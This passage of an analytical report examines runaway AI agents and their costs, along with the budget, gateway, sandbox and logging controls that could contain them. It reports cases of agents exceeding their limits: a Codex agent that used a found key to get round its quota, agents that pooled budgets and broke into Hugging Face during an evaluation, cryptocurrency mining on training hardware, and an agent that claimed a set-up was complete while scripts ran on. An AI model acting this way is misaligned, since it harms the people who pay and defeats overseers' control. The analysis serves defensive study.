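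Codex has a depth limit by default, although Cross blames the lack of one. That limit could still have allowed all 826 tasks, because the first agent could have started them a few at a time. A shared token budget would have stopped the run. OpenAI had written code for one in June, but *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* places the feature in the 0.147 test versions, and the user had a 0.144 test version.

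The agent may have changed models to get more computing power, but a faulty client could also have made the change. *Model Handoff Loop & MCP Bypass on gpt-5.6-terra* (2026), reported by another user on the same day, describes Codex switching without notice from one GPT-5.6 model to another. Cross also attributes the loss of most logs to the agent. About 2,550 older threads survived only as metadata, which doesn't show what removed their contents. Deliberate deletion by the agent would be more worrying than the bill, but a fault in a test version could also have removed them.

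Products can start many sessions even when no agent decides to. In *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, a Codex user blames Chronicle, a feature that writes summaries from screen recordings. Files labelled as ten-minute summaries appeared once a minute for long periods, although the user had denied permission to record the screen. The sessions that wrote them didn't start further sessions, so the number grew steadily rather than exponentially. The user considered the behaviour a bug and asked OpenAI for a refund.

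### Seventy agents on one research question

A product may spawn many agents by design. *Claude Code Spun Up 70 Agents Autonomously in Ultracode Mode* summarizes a post by a user who asked for a "deep search" and got about 70 agents in a four-phase process. The user hadn't designed the phases or asked for a particular number of agents, but had turned on ultracode, which lets Claude Code decide when to run a workflow.

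Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* advertises tens to hundreds of agents in one session and warns that they can use substantially more tokens than usual. The first time a workflow starts, Claude Code shows the planned run and asks for confirmation. Anthropic treats turning on ultracode as consent to large runs, so its checks on such runs no longer apply. A user who knows only that ultracode makes the agent work harder could easily be surprised by the size of a run.

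In *An autopsy of Claude Code's deep research*, Nikola Balic measured a similar run. The workflow used one agent to divide a question into five angles, five to search, 16 to read sources, 75 to check 25 claims (three agents per claim) and one to write the answer. The 98 agents made 533 tool calls and used 2.36 million tokens in about 13 minutes. At the list prices Balic gives, that cost between $12 and $59, depending on how many were output tokens.

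The phases ran once, in order, and nothing a searcher found could start another search, so the run was certain to end however many agents it used. Workflows that repeat until a check passes may never end, so they also need a cap on the total number of agents. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* lists limits of 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run, with the per-run limit meant to guard against runaway loops. At Balic's average of 24,000 tokens per agent, 1,000 agents would cost between $120 and $600.

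Deliberate spending can be far larger. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes roughly 100 Codex instances that processed 603 billion tokens in 30 days. Peter Steinberger's team of three ran them on purpose to review and fix code, and OpenAI, Steinberger's employer, paid the bill. The average of $2.16 per million tokens comes from this case. We therefore can't conclude from the number of agents and the size of the bill that something went wrong unless we also know what the owner intended.

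### Agents that repeated their work

An accounting agent at a financial company ran up about $50,000 in charges in under an hour. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case from Help Net Security's coverage of a Google Cloud and Mandiant report on security risks. The company had asked the agent to reconcile anomalies in a ledger and let it read and change billing databases. When the agent reached a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid API calls and disrupting live transactions before someone caught it.

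Google Cloud and Mandiant don't name the company in Churchill's version, which makes the case hard to check. The figures work out to more than four calls a second at an average of about $3.30 each. A single agent that waited for every answer could hardly spend that fast on model calls, so the agent probably ran many calls in parallel or used other expensive services. The story contains no sign of child agents. A limit on failed attempts would have stopped the loop after a few calls, and a spending limit would have stopped it before the bill grew large.

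Reed Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, describes a smaller loss in *AI makes mistakes, too*. Albergotti had asked Codex to revive an ambitious project after a glitch erased its chats. Codex reviewed the same data repeatedly on a remote computer while Albergotti travelled with a poor connection. It bought $5 of credit whenever the balance ran out, sometimes more than 20 times a day, with no limit on these purchases. Albergotti noticed the charges after returning home, when they came to just under $500, and got no refund.

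Codex's explanation to Albergotti was that the agent had followed the project's prompt too literally. That may be right, but a model asked to explain an earlier run can produce a plausible explanation that isn't based on what happened. The purchases appear to have been automatic Codex top-ups that Albergotti's settings allowed, not an attempt by the agent to get money.

Some loops come from the harness. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a Codex session that made 25,000 calls and produced nothing. The app kept freezing and restarting, and the user suspects a fault in how the client restarted and summarized its context. The session used 9.31 billion tokens, but the user later clarified that 97.9 percent of them were old context reread from the cache, which leaves about 196 million others.

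Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* traces another loop to Codex's goal mode, in which the agent keeps working until it reaches a stated goal. While the agent waits for a long job, the harness starts each new turn 0.03 seconds after the last one ends. Each time, the agent checks the job again and rereads hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. People tend to use goal mode for long tasks, so some of this difference is expected, but a harness that woke the agent only when the job had finished would avoid the repeated checks.

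A few long-lived agents can also use a great many tokens. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* reports that a single turn of rulestack's Claude Code agent lasted 23 hours and used 3,567,236,645 tokens. Twenty-two long-lived teammates accounted for 2.34 billion of them, an average of about 106 million each. The turn used about 45 times as many tokens as the agent's median run.

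In that median run, 97 percent of the tokens were cache reads. If the same was true of the long turn, it would have cost roughly $2,300 at the invented audit's input prices, far less than one would expect from the token count. The main problem was how long the agents ran and how often they reread their contexts. Claude Code's former cap of 200 agents would have allowed all 22 teammates, so a token budget or a limit on how long each one could run would have been more useful.

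### A rented scanner and a workaround for a quota

An agent can also spend heavily by renting computers. In May 2026 an agent tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network where people practise running internet infrastructure, in order to scan it. Lan Tian, who followed the episode, describes it in *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026). The agent set up its scanner on Amazon Web Services. According to InfoQ (2026), it used five machines far larger than the job needed and made a second copy of the whole set-up. The bill was $6,531.30, later reduced to $1,894.

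The task could easily have encouraged this, because DN42 draws on a block of $2^{120}$ addresses. Scanning the whole block at a billion addresses per second would take about $4 \times 10^{19}$ years, so adding machines would always have let the agent cover more addresses. An operator who understood the task would have limited the scan to addresses in use and set a spending limit.

Lan Tian also recounts attempts by other people to mislead the agent, waste its network traffic and trap it in pages of endless generated text, which may have increased the cost. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours. The agent had authority to rent the machines and seems to have used them for its assigned scan, so oversizing and a missing spending limit are enough to explain the case. It's still a useful warning, because an agent with the same authority and a different goal could have rented machines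 to run copies of itself.

Another Codex user reported the case that looks most like an agent seeking more resources. According to *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, Codex used up its subscription allowance and then wrote a program that sent requests through OpenAI's separately billed service, using an access key it took from a file in the project. The requests cost about $453 in one day. The user had set a monthly limit of $600 but was billed $812, and concluded that the limit only sent notifications.

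OpenAI's first-line support described the same mechanism, a local script that reads a key and makes billed calls. This supports the user's explanation but isn't an official finding about why the agent wrote the program. Under the three tests for resource acquisition, the agent got more model use than its subscription provided, and it apparently chose to do this so it could continue. But the task was unfinished, and someone had left a working key where the agent could read it, which the agent may have taken as permission to use it.

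On either reading, removing the key would have prevented the agent from getting around the limit this way. To tell whether the agent understood that it was exceeding its allowance, an investigator would need to read what it wrote just before it created the program.

### How an attacker can cause the same growth

An agent can make an attacker's work easier if it treats everything it reads as something to investigate. In September 2026, the security company Forcepoint simulated this with a research agent, as SC Media reported. A poisoned source gave the agent an answer and a long list of related topics. The agent's instructions were to investigate related items, so it looked them up and received more topics. With no limits, it made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10.

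A second agent had a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker (software that stops a run when it detects a suspicious pattern). It made one call and spent two cents. But the researchers had capped the unlimited agent at 500 calls and set the price at two cents a call for the demonstration, so the 500-to-1 ratio can't be used to estimate how large a real attack would become. If each answer listed three new topics and the agent followed all of them, it would reach 500 calls in the seventh round.

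The agent made tool calls and didn't start children. If it delegated each topic to a child with the same instructions, this material would produce runaway spawning. Forcepoint used an imitation source instead of a live website and had not seen this attack in the wild. Honest sources also contain long lists of related topics, so a circuit breaker that stops after one call, like the protected agent's, could prevent much legitimate research.

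Forcepoint took its scenario from a list of ten leading risks for language-model applications, published by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. OWASP uses the term "unbounded consumption" for applications that lack proper controls on their resource use. This risk rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth in 2026, which shows greater concern but doesn't measure the number of attacks.

OWASP gives an example of how a session can become expensive even when each request stays within its limit. As a conversation grows, the cost of one turn may rise from $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the increase were steady, the session would cost about $25, although no single request would look unusual. An attacker could run many such sessions at once. Forcepoint also describes prompts that lead a model to question its reasoning from every angle, which increases the number of thinking tokens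 without adding agents or tool calls.

Criminals with a stolen access key can run up large bills without using an agent. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small Mexican company that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's models. After someone obtained its key, it received a bill of $82,314 for about two days of use. An owner who saw only the total could mistake this for a runaway agent. With records of which key made each call, and from where, the owner could tell the difference.

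### What the cases have in common

Most of the documented cases look like faults in design or configuration. The table lists what grew and the most likely cause separately, because similar bills can have very different causes.

| Case | What grew | Most likely cause | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | Copies of a script | Faulty generated code | The developer, Sakana |
| Start-up hook | Agent sessions | A script that triggered itself | A user, through summaries |
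| 826 Codex tasks | Child tasks | Unclear, perhaps a faulty test version | A secondary news site |
| 70 research agents | Child agents | Intended behaviour | A user, through a summary |
| Accounting agent | Repeated calls | No stop after a failed tool | Google Cloud and Mandiant, through retellings |
| 23-hour turn | Repeated reading of context | Long-running teammates | The agent's owners |
| DN42 scan | Rented machines | Oversized set-up and no spending limit | A witness |
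| Codex quota | Access to a paid service | The agent worked around a limit | The user |

The largest systematic collection of cases is similar. Khan searched public reports about 21 software projects for building agents and collected 110 entries, including 63 confirmed overruns. The others are mostly requests for budget features or developers' acknowledgements that such features were missing.

| Main mechanism | Entries |
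|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to many agents | 11 |
| Settings the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Delegation accounts for only a tenth of the entries. The counts are uncertain, because two people who classified the entries separately agreed only moderately on their mechanisms. Even so, a builder who guards only against spawning too many child agents would miss most of these problems. Khan also found no case where developers prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. Developers often fixed the problem within days, but only after someone reported a loss.

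Software faults can produce exponential growth that an agent appears to have caused. In *Spawning fork/self-fork agents geometrically duplicates subagent records*, a user of the coding tool Cursor found that the number of records in its database doubled whenever an agent copied itself, and that the database could exceed 30 gigabytes. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed the fault. *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug* traces hundreds of unwanted processes to a broken system tool that listed every process on the machine as a child of Claude Code. Stopping or replacing the model would not have fixed either problem.

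Researchers have also searched code for faults that could cause runaway spending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found 74 potential endless loops in 47 of them (0.7 percent). Most involved unlimited retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. In one, the program kept asking a model for a plan until it got an acceptable one, with no cap on attempts, time or tokens. Code scans like this can't be used to estimate how often agents run away in use, because many loops come from an instruction or a model's choice rather than the code's structure.

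A model can start more and more agents because it is struggling with a task, without a software fault or a wish for resources. *CTFExplorer* (2026) tested agents on security exercises in which they had to break into several websites. Agents that found a way in had usually needed few helpers. In some runs, agents that hit dead ends started very many, and these rarely led to a recovery. An efficient resource-seeker would do the opposite, because these runs used the most helpers where they gained the least.

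### The cases nobody sees

These reports can't show how common runaway agents are or what share of them seek resources. Small overruns go unnoticed in ordinary bills, and a company that loses a large sum may prefer to settle privately with its provider. Khan's collection includes only public reports in English about established open-source projects, and Khan chose many of them by searching for words such as "runaway". The largest loss in the collection was about $2,150, much smaller than the sums in news stories, which suggests that journalists hear mainly about exceptional cases.

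Dramatic stories also spread when nobody can check them. *Sub-agent calls parent agent in a recursion bomb* (2026) is an anonymous account of a code reviewer whose children kept starting more children, until 4,096 agents were running at depth 12. The mechanism is plausible, but 4,096 is exactly $2^{12}$, so the number may have been calculated rather than logged. Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* describes 23 Claude Code children that cost $47,000 over a weekend. The story is weak evidence because it doesn't name the owner or include a bill, and Septim Labs sells tools for this problem.

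Selection bias could also hide the cases that matter most to people worried about agents acquiring resources. Nearly all of these cases became known because somebody noticed a frozen machine or an unexpectedly large bill. An agent that obtained a modest amount of extra computing power and used it well would cause neither, and if it also avoided drawing attention, its owner might never look for it. The reports support treating design faults as the first explanation for a huge, wasteful bill, but they provide much less evidence about agents that acquire resources quietly.

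### Logs that would distinguish a fault from pursuit of resources

An investigator first needs to know who or what decided to start each agent. For each one, the harness should record its parent, full task, model, depth and budget, and whether a user, a hook, a product feature or a model requested it. In the start-up hook case, these records would have shown the developer's script at the top of every branch. In the Codex case, they would show whether the client or the agent chose GPT-5.6 Sol.

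The record should also cover refusals and what the agent did next, such as repeating the identical call, searching for another key or editing its own limit. These entries should be read with caution, because *CTFExplorer* suggests that agents may respond to any obstacle by trying more of everything. The model's written reasoning before the workaround could help, though it may be incomplete.

Logs from one harness aren't enough to trace runaway spending. In the $453 case, Codex ran one command to start a separate Python program, which made the paid calls. Codex's request log therefore contained only normal subscription traffic, and the user found the paid calls on the billing page. To trace them, an investigator would have to match three records by time: the command in Codex, the program it started on the computer, and the provider's list of requests made with the key the program used.

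According to InfoQ, AWS records an action, such as starting a machine or calling a model, within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. By then, the operator of the DN42 scanner had shut it down. An alert on new machines could have arrived in time to prevent most of the bill.

An agent that can delete its own records can destroy the evidence of its intentions, so the harness should send copies to storage the agent can't change. The copies also have to be readable. Codex's newer multi-agent system encrypts the task a parent sends to a child, and the user's local log contains only the encrypted text. A user could see that an agent had started 826 children but not what it had asked them to do.

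Logs need to record people's messages as well as agents'. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which the researchers thought two agents were stuck in an endless conversation, and the agents' owner panicked and took one down. They later learned that a user had stepped in every few messages to keep the agents writing. In deliberate tests, agents left background jobs running with no end condition, including two scripts that ran forever, while one agent announced that the set-up was complete. A record of each message's sender would have shown that the user was prolonging the conversation, and a list of running processes would have revealed the scripts.

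Even complete logs can take enormous effort to interpret. OpenAI used other agents to search more than 7 billion logs when it investigated its agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). Few users could do anything similar. For an ordinary delegation tree, a short record of every new agent, refused request and use of a credential would be much easier to search, and would be enough to answer most of the questions these cases leave open.

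## Do limits hold when agents can go round them?

Every limit on a delegation tree assumes that something counts all the work done for the task, and that the agents can't change the count. The proof that a conserved budget limits the whole tree depends on both assumptions. If either fails, the proof still holds, but only for the work that the harness counts. In the $453 case, for example, a token budget based on Codex's own request log wouldn't have counted the paid calls.

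### Where a limit can sit

| Place | What it counts | What it misses | Who can change it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing, unless the model keeps count | Anything the model overlooks or ignores | Anyone whose text reaches the model | When the model obeys |
| Harness | Agents it starts and calls it makes | Programs that make their own calls | The user, and any agent that can edit its files | Before each call or new agent |
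| Gateway | Model calls from any program that uses it | Calls by another route, rented machines | Its administrator | Before each call |
| Provider account | All model use billed to the account | Other accounts and providers | The account's administrators | At once, or after a billing delay |
| Operating system | Processes, memory and processor time on one machine | Tokens, money, other machines | The machine's administrator | When a process asks for more |
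| Cloud account | Machines and services rented through it | Other accounts | Its administrators, and any key with that right | Quotas at once, cost alerts up to a day later |

The prompt is the weakest place to put a limit, but it can still make a large difference. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often agents attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate with Codex's normal harness and system prompt was less than 1 percent of the rate with the sparser prompts used in research. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven agents misbehaving if 700 would have done so otherwise. Because the harness and prompt changed together, the prompt's wording may account for only part of the drop.

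A harness can check the command an agent runs, but not necessarily what the resulting program does. If the harness runs under the same user account as the agent's commands, the agent may also be able to edit the settings file that holds the limit, much as the AI Scientist tried to edit its time limit. Builders can prevent this by running the agent's commands in a sandbox and keeping the settings and the counter outside it. The documented exemptions from Claude Code's caps are a different kind of gap, because the harness detects the extra agents and allows them.

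A gateway is a separate server that forwards model calls to the provider. It holds the real access key and gives each run a temporary key that works only at the gateway. If an agent writes a script that calls a model, the script has to use the temporary key too, so its calls come out of the same budget. This works only if the agent has no other key and the network blocks direct connections to providers. A gateway can't enforce a depth limit by itself, because it can't distinguish 20 agents from one program making 20 calls at once.

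A limit on the provider account covers every key on the account, including ones the builder has forgotten, but if a runaway tree of agents reaches it, everyone else on the account is cut off too. Some account limits don't stop usage, as the user in the $453 case apparently found, whereas Anthropic's monthly cap does end access. An owner should check whether a limit stops usage before relying on it.

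A delay matters most when a tree is still growing. If each level is three times as large as the last and takes two minutes, then when an alert comes ten minutes late, the newest level is 243 times as large as it was when the tree crossed the limit.

Operating-system limits apply to every process, whatever started it, so they would have helped with the start-up hook that kept launching Claude Code. They are less useful against ordinary delegation, because most of an agent's work happens on the provider's servers. A harness can therefore run 200 agents inside a single process and stay far below any process limit. Restricting network access helps more, because a program that can reach only the gateway can't spend money anywhere else.

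Some developers now build these controls into the systems that run agents. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a system called ROCK that gives each task its own sandbox. A central service allocates the machines' resources, and a proxy restricts which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been adding two separate layers of network isolation for its riskiest work, one around the sandbox and one around the group of machines it runs on. If one layer fails, the other still enforces the limit, unless the same fault disables both. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network boundary.

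### A million tokens and a cloud key

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000,000 tokens to process an archive of scanned documents. It also gives the agent a key to its cloud account for storing the results, but the key happens to allow renting machines too. The agent uses 60,000 tokens to read a sample and write a script. The script rents 20 machines, installs an open-weight model on each one and divides the archive among them.

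Each machine costs $4 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second by handling many documents at once. Together they generate 72 million tokens an hour, or 72 times the agent's budget, while the harness's counter stays at 60,000. At the invented audit's price for uncached input, the 1,000,000 tokens in that budget would have cost $5. The company strictly limited that expense but set no limit on the machines, which cost $1,920 a day.

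The agent may have gone round the limit without meaning to. Renting machines is a sensible way to process an archive, and a prompt that mentions only tokens gives the agent no reason to avoid it. But if the models on those machines can run commands and have a copy of the key used to rent them, they can rent more machines, with no budget to limit the growth.

Most of the limits in the table would do nothing here. The harness records one command that ran for a few seconds. The rented machines run the model themselves, so the gateway records no extra calls and the model provider's bill doesn't change. A process limit on the agent's own computer doesn't reach the new machines. A quota of two machines on the cloud account would block the third immediately, while a cost alert might arrive only after the company had spent almost $2,000.

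The simplest fix is a key that can only store files. If the task really needs machines, the harness can keep the key and rent them on the agent's behalf, using one dollar budget for everything. With $50, the agent could ask for six machines for two hours. The harness would reserve $48 before renting them and schedule their shutdown from the cloud account, where the agent couldn't cancel it. It would reject a request for a seventh machine. The conservation rule then works again, because all the agent's spending goes through one counter. However, the harness needs a price for every service the agent may use, and some charges, such as data transfer, are hard to predict.

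Hiding the key from the agent doesn't control how the agent uses it. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes "agent resource hijacking", in which an attacker gets an agent to use a resource on their behalf. An agent may refuse to reveal a key and still use it to carry out an outsider's request. In the example, an attacker could put a request for extra processing in one of the scanned documents, and the harness would approve it if enough money remained. The budget wouldn't prevent the misuse, but it would limit the loss to $50.

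Agents can also overload shared services, and a token budget doesn't measure that load. OpenAI reports that on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic from agents made an internal service for software packages unavailable. A shared service needs its own limit on each run's use, or one busy group of agents can make it unavailable to everyone else.

### When agents pool their budgets

Counting every token isn't enough if agents can do one another's work. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a known flaw in a program. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and gave them budgets of different sizes, some large enough to run for several days. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that about 1,200 of the agents began to cooperate and that about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging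 Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

This case shows what can happen to separate budgets once agents are in contact, though it wasn't runaway spawning, because OpenAI had launched the agents separately. After concluding that its task was impossible, one agent met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It sent the newcomer its notes, reasoning that an agent with that much left could take over the research. The newcomer skipped some work that the first agent had already done and went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

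The successor's tokens came from a separate budget that OpenAI had allocated for a separate attempt. In a delegation tree with a conserved budget, they would have come out of its predecessor's budget. The first agent's budget limited how long that agent could run, but the successor was able to continue its project.

Coordinators also had recruiters look for agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to try experiments that could ruin their own chances at the task. An agent that is about to stop anyway loses little if an experiment crashes it, and the others keep what it learned. Many recruits also believed they had already disqualified themselves. One hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but the others persuaded it, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another agent, however, abandoned its own risky experiment after deciding that the danger to its task outweighed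 the benefit.

This result complicates the use of budget messages. In their web-search experiments, Liu and colleagues used the messages to tell agents to be more careful and selective as their budget ran down. In a group, the same information shows which members the group can most easily do without. A builder can't assume that an agent with few tokens left can do little harm, so limits on dangerous actions shouldn't loosen as the budget shrinks.

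Suppose $n$ agents have budgets $B_1$ to $B_n$. If they are really isolated, the work on agent $i$'s task can't use more than $B_i$. If they can share work, the limit on any one project becomes

$$B_1 + B_2 + \dots + B_n.$$

If each agent had a hypothetical budget of 1,000,000 tokens, 1,200 agents could use 1.2 billion tokens on the same project. That total is a limit only if no new agents join, and OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, many of which did. Notes also remain available after the agents that wrote them have stopped, so a new agent can start from the group's latest result with a full budget.

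Waste can spread through a group of agents in the same way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent acting on a false estimate of how much its tools consume can waste only its own budget, but other agents may rely on the estimate too. If ten agents with 100,000 tokens each accept it, the possible loss rises from 100,000 tokens to 1,000,000.

The budgets don't seem to have ended the incident either. Many of the cooperating agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, since the agents hadn't been discussing a time when many of them would run out of budget. Smaller budgets might still have reduced the number involved, because OpenAI found that the longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to join the others.

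A budget for each agent doesn't limit a group that can share work. The group needs a shared budget covering every agent that can reach the same files, services or messages, whether or not those agents have a common parent. It also needs a way to stop them all together. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt every run of a given test or type of agent, which would stop separate agents together just as a stop command stops the descendants of one parent.

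Some details of this account may be wrong because the investigators relied on AI agents, often in large nested trees of child agents, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The model calls cost roughly $400,000 over six days. The investigators caught a number of the agents' errors and expect that others remain.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) drew wide attention to an incident during the development of Alibaba's agent model ROME. The original paper, *Let It Flow*, confirms the central claim that an agent used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency (run calculations that earn digital money). It hadn't been told to do this, and its tasks didn't require it.

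A token budget would have counted the commands that started the mining but not the hours of computing that followed. A quota on processors might have missed it too, because if an agent diverts 20 of 1,000 processors, all 1,000 are still in use. To notice the change, someone has to check what the processors are doing as well as how many are in use. The team first learned of the problem from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged suspicious network traffic, rather than from its own training measurements. The team at first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker.

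It isn't clear which model did the mining. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section on preparing training data, and other models produced some of that data. A later post on X, attributed to the team, gives a more ordinary explanation. It says that a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server simulated a miner so that there would be a suspicious process to find, and that nothing outside the sandbox was affected.

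That explanation is plausible for a single run, but it fits poorly with the paper, which describes security violations that recurred over several runs and real processors diverted from training. The paper is the more detailed source, so the diversion probably happened, though the reason for it remains unknown.

### Were these agents acquiring resources?

The three tests for resource acquisition give a clearer answer for the Hugging Face incident than for ROME.

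| Test | Hugging Face incident | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| More than anyone granted? | Yes, access to another company's systems | Yes, training hardware put to an unauthorized use |
| Continued after the task? | Mostly no, since the tasks were unfinished | Not reported |
| Chosen as a means? | Yes, according to many agents' written reasoning | Unclear |

In the Hugging Face case, agents went beyond their permitted access, but there is no evidence that any agent exceeded its own token budget. The evidence on motive comes from an AI classifier's labels for 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about how the test would score them or access to the scoring system, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

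*Let It Flow* calls ROME's mining an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase could mean that the agent mined to get money or computing power for some purpose, or only that the mining was a by-product of training. The paper quotes no reasoning from the agent and doesn't say what the proceeds were for.

Another possible explanation is that these agents were only trying to pass a test. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluation, and has good evidence for this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the cooperating agents discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could finish their tasks apparently had much less reason to look for help.

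Experts quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* disagree over whether the agent went rogue. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says it didn't, because it did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far from what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

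An agent that wants only to pass a test may still acquire resources, since in Bostrom's argument extra resources can serve any goal, including that one. The danger is narrower, though, if agents take extra resources only when a task is impossible. A builder can then prevent much of the trouble by removing impossible tasks and letting agents report failure without a penalty. An agent that takes resources whenever they are available would need much stricter control.

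Some of the behaviour fits neither reading well. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't give up a large remaining budget to help others, even if it thought its chances were poor. Training may explain this. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to unofficial channels. It also found training runs in which a model had earned reward by breaking into off-limits parts of its environment. A model trained this way may look for extra access out of habit, without first working out whether it would help.

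### Whether agents seek more than a task needs

An experiment could separate these explanations by testing whether agents take computing power they don't need. In a sealed test environment, researchers would leave extra computing power within reach and tell the agents not to use it. Some agents would get an easy task and an ample budget, others a task they could finish only with the extra computing power, and others a task that would be impossible even with it.

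Agents whose only goal is to pass a task should leave the extra resource alone when the task is easy. If they take it anyway, they either value resources more generally or have learned a habit of taking them in training. Researchers could tell these apart by offering an obviously useless resource, such as storage that nothing can read from. An agent that considers whether a resource is useful should ignore it, while one acting from habit may still take it. Agents may also behave better if they suspect they are being tested, so the resource would have to look like an ordinary part of the environment.

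The number of runs matters because these systems use so many agents. If 1 percent of agents would take the resource, there is still about a 5 percent chance that none would do so in 300 runs. Among 20,000 agents, the same rate would produce about 200 cases. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 runs without a case.

Existing records could answer part of the question sooner. OpenAI could check whether any agents whose ExploitGym tasks were solvable kept seeking access after finding a legitimate solution. For ROME, the logs should show which model was running, what its task was, whether the miner was connected to a service that would have paid out real money, and whether it stopped when the task ended.
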